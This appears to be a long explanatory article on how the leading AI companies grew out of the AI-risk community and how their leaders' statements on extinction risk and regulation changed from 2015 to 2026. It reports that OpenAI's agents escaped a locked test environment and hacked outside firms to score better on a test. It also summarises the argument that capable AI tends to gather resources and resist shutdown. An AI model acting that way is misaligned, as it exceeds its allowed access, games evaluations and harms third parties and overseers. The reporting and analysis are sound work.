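# How AI companies' ties to safety-concerned researchers shape public debate about AI risk

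## How the leading AI companies grew out of a community that feared AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the world's most capable general AI models, all grew partly out of a small community of researchers, writers and donors who feared that such models could lead to human extinction. One member of that community introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Others gave OpenAI a large share of the donations that funded its first years, and others founded Anthropic and provided its initial funding. Today some members of the community work at the companies, some advise governments about them, and some campaign to stop them. Observers disagree about how these ties have affected public debate about the dangers of AI.

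People in the field call such firms frontier AI companies. The group also includes Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Both are useful comparisons because the community had much less to do with starting them.

### AI risk and alignment

In this debate, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. It does not cover present harms, such as biased hiring software or faked videos, which other researchers and critics focus on.

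The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious, and AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out his reasoning. An AI system picks the actions that score best on some measure of how good the outcome will be. Human values are hard to pin down, so the measure may not match them. Whatever its goal, a capable enough system will also tend to gather physical and computing resources and to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the point with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

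Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and the field that studies that problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, but later concluded that it would probably kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first. His essays, many of them on the web forum LessWrong, and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew many of today's prominent researchers into the field. Much of the field's money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

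Universities mostly avoided research on AI risk. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Someone who wanted to work on it in the early 2010s therefore had few possible employers, one of which was DeepMind.

### Pessimists and optimists

Safety-concerned researchers, meaning people who work on AI largely because of AI risk, disagree about whether anyone will solve alignment while companies are building the AI. Optimists think researchers will probably manage it, and pessimists think they probably won't.

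MIRI is the pessimists' best-known institution. Its staff spent much of the 2010s on mathematical questions, such as how an agent could reason about itself or cooperate with a copy of itself, hoping to understand goal-directed intelligence before anybody built a powerful version of it. MIRI has since turned to campaigning. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to explain the institute, puts MIRI's estimate of the chance of doom at about 99 per cent. According to the essay, MIRI wants a complete stop to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work), but does not much expect to achieve it.

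The optimists' programme took shape around 2016. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, traces it chiefly to two people in *What just happened?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had written for LessWrong since 2010 and co-authored several mathematical papers, began to argue that AGI might be "prosaic", meaning that developers might reach it with known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could start work on alignment immediately, using existing systems. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the broad worry about AI as small engineering questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would let it clean faster. This approach led to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs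 and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelmingly strong ones, so that people would learn little from experiments on weak systems and could not recover from the first serious failure. Christiano expected gradual progress, in which faults would appear early, while they did little damage, and people could correct them. Ngo has since moved to MIRI's kind of research and judges the optimists harshly, yet he grants that events have supported Christiano on both the pace of progress and the techniques. This concession carries some weight because it comes from an opponent, but it does not settle whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, which is the question the pessimists care about most.

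"Optimist" and "pessimist" are relative labels. Steven Byrnes, a pessimist, complains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) of "bizarrely over-optimistic" colleagues, meaning those who put the chance of doom at 50 per cent or less. Few people outside the field would call that optimism. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for his co-workers and then published it. He holds the view in the title, but also thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. The field doesn't divide neatly into two camps either. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, two rejected it, and several criticised MIRI. Nobody from MIRI was free to take part, so the sample leans towards the optimists.

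### DeepMind, 2010

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, gave talks warning about AGI, and commented on LessWrong in its early days. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would take AGI seriously at a time when most scientists considered the term disreputable.

DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel had helped to start in 2006. At the 2009 meeting, Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel, where both talked about saving the world, as The New Atlantis reported. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind that draws on unusual access to Hassabis, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel, according to the newsletter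 Millicosm's *Book Review*. Mallaby adds that Thiel took the recommendation seriously because he had known Yudkowsky for about six years and had never heard him recommend a company before. Yudkowsky's part was limited to this introduction and endorsement, at a time when DeepMind had few of either, and Thiel's partner Luke Nosek did most of the work of getting their fund to invest.

Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because the bet was contrarian, but by late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream to invest more, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby. He went further in a September 2025 lecture, where he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as Gizmodo reported.

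A year after DeepMind began, an interviewer for LessWrong asked Legg, one of the founders, how likely it was that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. Legg replied that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reprints part of this reply from a 2017 profile. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's safety work, including research on a "big red button" for halting a misbehaving system. Ngo recalls that by 2018 Hassabis held nearly all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had also recently set up two teams, one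 to make AGI safe and another, which some colleagues nicknamed the danger team, to build it.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its belief that a single careful group stood the best chance of building AGI safely. He imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded site, something like the Manhattan Project. In 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google, mainly for its computing power. Facebook, now Meta, had offered more money, but Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

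### OpenAI, 2015

Having a single careful group build AI works only if no one else competes. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014 but lost to Google. He feared AI in the hands of one large corporation, and Google's co-founder Larry Page had alarmed him by calling it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both soon backed a rival. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him after hearing DeepMind's plans.

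That rival was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others launched as a non-profit in December 2015. By then, Musk and Altman had both publicly called AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In an email to Musk earlier that year, later made public through litigation, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Both fear of AI and rivalry with Google are evident in this record, and it is hard to tell now how much each mattered.

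In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Mallaby's history supports the claim about DeepMind. The claim about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word, and he may have enjoyed the irony of crediting Yudkowsky, who regarded the founding of OpenAI as a disaster.

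The community later began to fund work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first heard MIRI's argument in 2007 and did not believe it, in part because no impressive experts endorsed it. He published a long critique in 2012, then gradually changed his mind. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a self-described shallow overview of a topic new to its staff, found it plausible that machines would do many or all cognitive tasks within the century. In 2015 Karnofsky began making grants to reduce AI risk through Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

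In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, as VentureBeat noted in a 2023 article on the companies' ties, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had announced pledges of $1 billion at its launch but received only about $133 million in donations, by TechCrunch's count. If that count is right, Open Philanthropy gave more than a fifth of those donations. It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

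### Anthropic, 2021

Christiano and Amodei both worked at OpenAI in these years, and Amodei ran its safety team. He also led the effort to scale up its language models, from the small GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. His case for doing so came from the optimists' programme. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, as she reports in *Empire of AI*, that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. On this reasoning, alignment research needs powerful models to study, so somebody has to build them. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company.

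At the end of 2020, Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. VentureBeat attributes the split to objections to OpenAI's direction, including its relationship with Microsoft. Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave the alignment problem as its motive. Its researchers built an early ancestor of Claude, the company's commercial assistant. Ngo finds this absurd because they had to invent the assistant before they could align it. An optimist would reply that nobody can run experiments on a system that does not exist.

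Anthropic's early funding came from people who shared the fear of AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the first round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had been worried about AI for about ten years. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard him speak at a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, and reported in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) that he had no doubt someone would soon create a superior AI and worried that it would wipe out humanity. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led a second round of $580 million, months before his exchange collapsed in fraud. Many of Anthropic's early staff were also effective altruists. The New York Times wrote in 2023, in a passage VentureBeat quotes, that no other major lab embodied the movement's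 ethos so fully.

Open Philanthropy donated $30 million to OpenAI, while Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried bought shares in Anthropic. These investors had reasons to fear AI, but they also stood to profit if the company did well.

### Four kinds of tie

People who argue about AI companies' ties to safety researchers often have different ties in mind. One kind is the founding tie, where people start a company because of AI risk. It is strongest at Anthropic, where most of the founders had worked in or near AI safety. It is weaker at DeepMind, where Legg is the main link, and mixed with rivalry at OpenAI. Founding ties are evidence of motives at the start, but weak evidence about a company ten years and many billions of dollars later.

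Donors who feared AI funded OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years, and the same donors fund much of the outside research that the public relies on for an independent view. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023. At the time, the center got over 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat.

Employment ties are the most numerous, and researchers who change companies take knowledge with them. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and, according to a passage by Mallaby that Ngo quotes, told his new colleagues that they had to catch up on language models. Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and later to Anthropic. Employees depend on their company for salary, shares and access to its models, so employment ties matter most when judging who can speak freely.

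Ties of informal advice and friendship are the hardest to document. Open Philanthropy disclosed some in its write-up of the OpenAI grant. Dario Amodei and Christiano, then both at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky later married her, left OpenAI's board in 2021, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Christiano left OpenAI to found a research non-profit and later took a senior safety post in the US government. He is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, found that people in the field generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. It acknowledged that the conflicts look bad and that people in such a small circle can mistake their agreement for truth.

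Accounts of how these ties affected public debate emphasise different kinds of ties. More than one account can be true, and an account may be true of one company but not another. One, which focuses on the founders, holds that the companies sincerely took up the concern and have shown it through costly signals, meaning acts that an insincere company would not be willing to take. Another, which focuses on jobs and grants, holds that the companies co-opted the optimists, which gave the companies credibility and weakened criticism, whether or not anyone intended it. Some pessimists say they were marginalised, and that the companies and their allies caused people with the bleakest views to lose positions, money, access or credibility. Many critics, including researchers who study present harms, think that talk of catastrophe serves the companies' own interests because it makes their products sound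 powerful and invites regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

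## What company leaders have said about AI risk since 2015

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly endorsed the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Over the years, they have changed their tone and what they want from governments.

### The warnings of 2015 and 2023

In February 2015, ten months before he helped to launch OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, quotes another line from the post, in which Altman wrote that if humans stopped being the fittest species, "we may go away". In June 2015 he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before then. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*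 includes the remark in a December 2024 survey of technology executives' statements about extinction. Elon Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and collects such quotations by company.

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the leaders took their warnings to governments. Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and OpenAI said it would proceed as if the risks were existential. Altman then urged the US Senate to set up federal licensing and outside audits for AI. OpenAI also proposed an international agency for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and said it should focus on existential risk.

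In May of that year Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a statement one sentence long. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it reads, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The Future of Life Institute lists these signatories from the companies:

- OpenAI: Altman, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo.
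- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and two other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.
- Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim.
- xAI: the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk.

Nobody from Meta is on the list of signatories. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed, and so did Bill Gates, who no longer had a formal role at the company.

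The statement is the clearest evidence that the heads of all three companies were willing to publicly acknowledge the possibility of extinction. It is very short and contains no probability, date, or call for specific action, so people who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside people who wanted to build AI quickly and carefully.

In July 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. In September Musk told senators that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". In October Hassabis said that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

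### A more cheerful tone, 2023 to 2025

Altman's tone changed first. In an interview just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and added, "I think it's going to be great." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction, as Obsolete points out, and the only specific drawback it mentions is upheaval in the labour market. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he predicted that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly.

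Altman's advice to legislators changed too. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his request to the Senate two years earlier for licensing, which is a form of government approval. He may have come to think that AI was less dangerous, that the government would handle approval badly, or that China was catching up, but his testimony doesn't show which.

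In November 2025, OpenAI as a company still wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It said safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself. It also wrote that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. About six months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had warned Congress against an approval requirement.

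Amodei also offered a more hopeful message in "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay from October 2024 on how good a world with advanced AI could be. Obsolete describes the essay as partly a conscious answer to his reputation as a "doomer". He still gave warnings, saying in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He worried that misuse and AI acting on its own could threaten millions of lives.

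Google's leaders differed in what they said about AI risk. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI resembled nuclear energy and could be "terribly destructive", and that he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people. Legg said that AI could and should be regulated. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei called the same summit a "missed opportunity" because it had not treated the risks with enough urgency.

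### From transparency to testing, January to July 2026

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, was much darker than "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He called this period a "rite of passage" that would test the species. But he also criticised what he called doomerism, meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In his view, some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that the right place to start was transparency legislation, which would make AI companies disclose how they test their models and what they find.

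In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman wrote in a post afterward that fear and anxiety about AI "is justified", and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, replied that Altman and the other chief executives had themselves described AI in existential terms for a decade. But around the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction", and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win.

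By June, both companies were discussing a slowdown. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of advanced AI, but it did not announce a pause of its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the leading companies to work out a coordinated way to slow down or pause, and that its research institute would study what a credible pause would require. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

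OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before Anthropic's post, but the following Monday Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* presented the two posts as part of a growing call for a slowdown. The phrase "when needed" does not specify who would decide or on what evidence.

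Amodei also asked for much stronger regulation in June than he had in January. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might create pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. It therefore backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wrote that the risks were now clearly here. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed governments and banks.

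Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research by AI that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model or force its withdrawal, but only because of those dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. He added that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules. He did not want such rules yet, and wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

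Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he wanted a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, and binding rules could follow. He modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, preferred something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He proposed a US-led forum that would certify companies and countries. Those that failed to comply could lose access to the best models and to markets.

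Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans and found a lot of agreement. All three men wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release and the United States to set the terms, and none wanted heavy rules for ordinary AI. They disagreed mainly about who should have the final say. Under Amodei's plan, a federal agency could stop a release from the start, whereas Hassabis would have given the industry time to show that voluntary reviews worked. Altman's plan was closer to the licensing he requested in 2023 than to his 2025 testimony.

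### The calls for a slowdown, July to November 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. In a podcast interview reported in The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". He said OpenAI had paused its testing while it improved the containment, and that the industry might eventually have to slow down together. He also told reporters in Washington that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

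That month, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international system to pace AI development. OpenAI's official response was more cautious than Altman's remarks. According to NDTV, the company said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", when progress might have become too fast. Anthropic replied that its research on self-improving AI already pointed to a need for tools to slow development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

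By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had established shared safety standards. His criticism is a strong one for him to make because it includes his own employer.

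Then, within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of four companies endorsed a slowdown, starting with Amodei in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic had always tried to take a middle way, he wrote, by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that this was not enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even after such a slowdown.

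*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay. Musk, whose company was by then called SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed at 12.30 that "we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis wrote that evening that the essay pointed to "the right path forward", but that the details needed working through.

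Amodei qualified his commitment by saying that democracies could slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian governments allowed. He had the Chinese Communist Party chiefly in mind, and wrote that if democracies slowed any further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. How much slowing this permits depends on the size of the lead, which is disputed. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

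Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei spoke to the United Nations Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council…* that Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said AI could be a risk to all of humanity "if managed poorly". He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards. Altman asked for international standards and for quick, accurate reporting of safety incidents. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global controls.

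Both men also made promises about their own companies. Altman said that OpenAI was not locked in a race it could not slow down, and that it had "unilaterally slowed down" before and would do so again. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it released was safe. These promises did not depend on what other companies or China did, but they were narrower than the appeal of 12 September. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes them as commitments to delay the release of new models if the companies recognise a threat. A company can delay a release while continuing to build more capable models internally. Both companies had released new models in the days before the meeting.

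In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

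Of the three leaders, Altman changed his position on regulation the most. Amodei kept warning of catastrophe but called for increasingly strong measures, and Hassabis's warnings changed the least.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | (founded in 2021) | |
| 2023 | Altman signs the extinction statement and asks the Senate for licensing | Amodei signs the statement and warns senators about biological weapons | Hassabis and Legg sign the statement; Hassabis compares AI risk with climate change |
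| 2024 | Altman's "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction | Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" describes the benefits of AI | |
| 2025 | Altman: requiring government approval would be "disastrous"; the company calls superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" | Amodei: very powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 | Hassabis: AI could be "terribly destructive" |
| 2026, January to July | Company: an international body should be able to slow development "when needed" | Company: the world should have the option to pause; Amodei: a regulator should be able to block models | Hassabis: a standards body should review models, voluntarily at first |
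| 2026, September | Altman: "we need to pace the frontier" | Amodei: slow down, within the limits of the American lead over China | Hassabis: the direction is right, but the details need work |

### Company documents and other large companies

A list of quotations may be unrepresentative because whoever compiles it chooses them. Three more systematic sources help to show how typical the quotations are.

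The Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies and their leaders communicated about extreme risks up to late 2025. It judged that Anthropic and its leaders discussed them regularly and without prompting. OpenAI and its leaders sometimes discussed them, though Altman had become slightly more optimistic. Google DeepMind's leaders often raised extreme risks in interviews, but its corporate communications rarely did. At xAI, nearly all the warnings came from Musk himself rather than the company. Meta and its leaders rarely addressed the subject except to play it down. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba's leaders rarely discussed extreme risks in public, while Z.ai's chief executive had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe.

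The comparison is useful because it separates what a company publishes from what its founders tell journalists. But it relies on selected quotations and the institute's own judgement, and it includes no count of how often people made such statements. The institute also has its own position in the debate, since it organised the call for a prohibition that Z.ai's chief executive signed. Its assessment predates all the statements from 2026.

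In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied official documents rather than executives. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company, for a total of 75 documents collected by July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading texts closely to see how the wording gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem natural. Two of the researchers developed a set of labels and tested it on samples, and one of them then applied it to the whole collection.

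The researchers found that all three companies described safety as a responsibility shared between companies, users and governments, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. The companies listed risks ranging from bias to bioweapons and systems acting against their designers' intentions. They welcomed some kinds of regulation and resisted others. Anthropic wanted rules as "surgical" as possible, and Google wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation worked best in the vast majority of cases. This suggested to the researchers that the companies were presenting themselves as the natural guardians of AI safety while leaving little room for outside control. They cite, for example, OpenAI's claim that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That claim is close to Amodei's earlier argument that alignment research needs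 powerful models to study.

De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings depend on their own standpoint and do not generalise, and that they had no access to internal documents. They also began from a broad idea of safety that includes fairness and accountability, so they were likely to notice when a company left these out. The documents they collected come from different years, and in one OpenAI still describes GPT-4, released in 2023, as its latest model. The study is therefore good evidence of how the companies wrote about safety, but it can't show whether their language changed between 2023 and 2025, or how much of it was about extinction. It also predates the 2026 proposals for mandatory testing, which are much less favourable to self-regulation than the passages it quotes.

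The widest comparison, *Unmitigated?* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), covers big companies in every industry. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and searched their annual reports and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked the results. The study found no acknowledgement of any of these risks by 32 of the 100 largest companies. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated that 62 per cent acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent. Each company in the random sample counts nine times, so the estimate implies that about 65 of those 100 acknowledged none.

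The risks companies mentioned were mostly familiar ones, such as discrimination, cyberattacks and fraud. Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe 272 experts on AI risk thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of a race that puts speed before safety, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have discussed at length. Among the 13 companies in this group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

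That last finding does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the researchers chose companies by stock-market value and neither was publicly traded. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was in the sample, but the study covered corporate documents, so Hassabis's interviews would not have counted. The researchers collected nearly all the documents by February 2026, before the year's most dramatic statements.

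Other technology executives had said much less about extinction than the leaders of the three AI companies. Obsolete reviewed their statements in December 2024 and found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry uses to train its models, compared the technology to a microwave oven and told a reporter that he had never once worried about it.

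## The view that the companies sincerely took up the concern

The simplest explanation for these warnings is that the people giving them are afraid. On this view, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted a fear that others had already developed, started companies partly because of it, and hired people who shared it.

Supporters of this view usually begin by noting that researchers were warning about AI before any of these companies existed, and that the founders repeated the warnings when they had no product to promote. Supporters also argue that warning of danger is an unusual way to sell a product, since few businesses tell customers that the product might kill them. Someone can accept all of this and still think the companies are doing great harm.

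### Warnings older than the companies

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, had often heard the claim that chief executives invented AI risk to promote their products. She replied on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, with a year-by-year account of her time among people who worried about AI. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why AI risk was worth working on. In 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, she was still unconvinced, and she went to stay with some of them for a few months and argued with them. She estimated that about twenty of them lived in the South Bay, near San Francisco.

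By 2014 Grace was working at MIRI, where most people thought the danger was at least a decade away and disagreed about whether that made early work futile. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Her account mentions Anthropic only in its last line, which covers 2021.

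Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, make a similar argument in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence. They write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the pair co-founded OpenAI, and told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems larger. If their account is accurate, the founders accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about AI but rejected their advice against starting an AI company.

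David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly desperate. In his view, they believed they were a few years from building something that scared them, and they wanted someone to step in and defuse the race.

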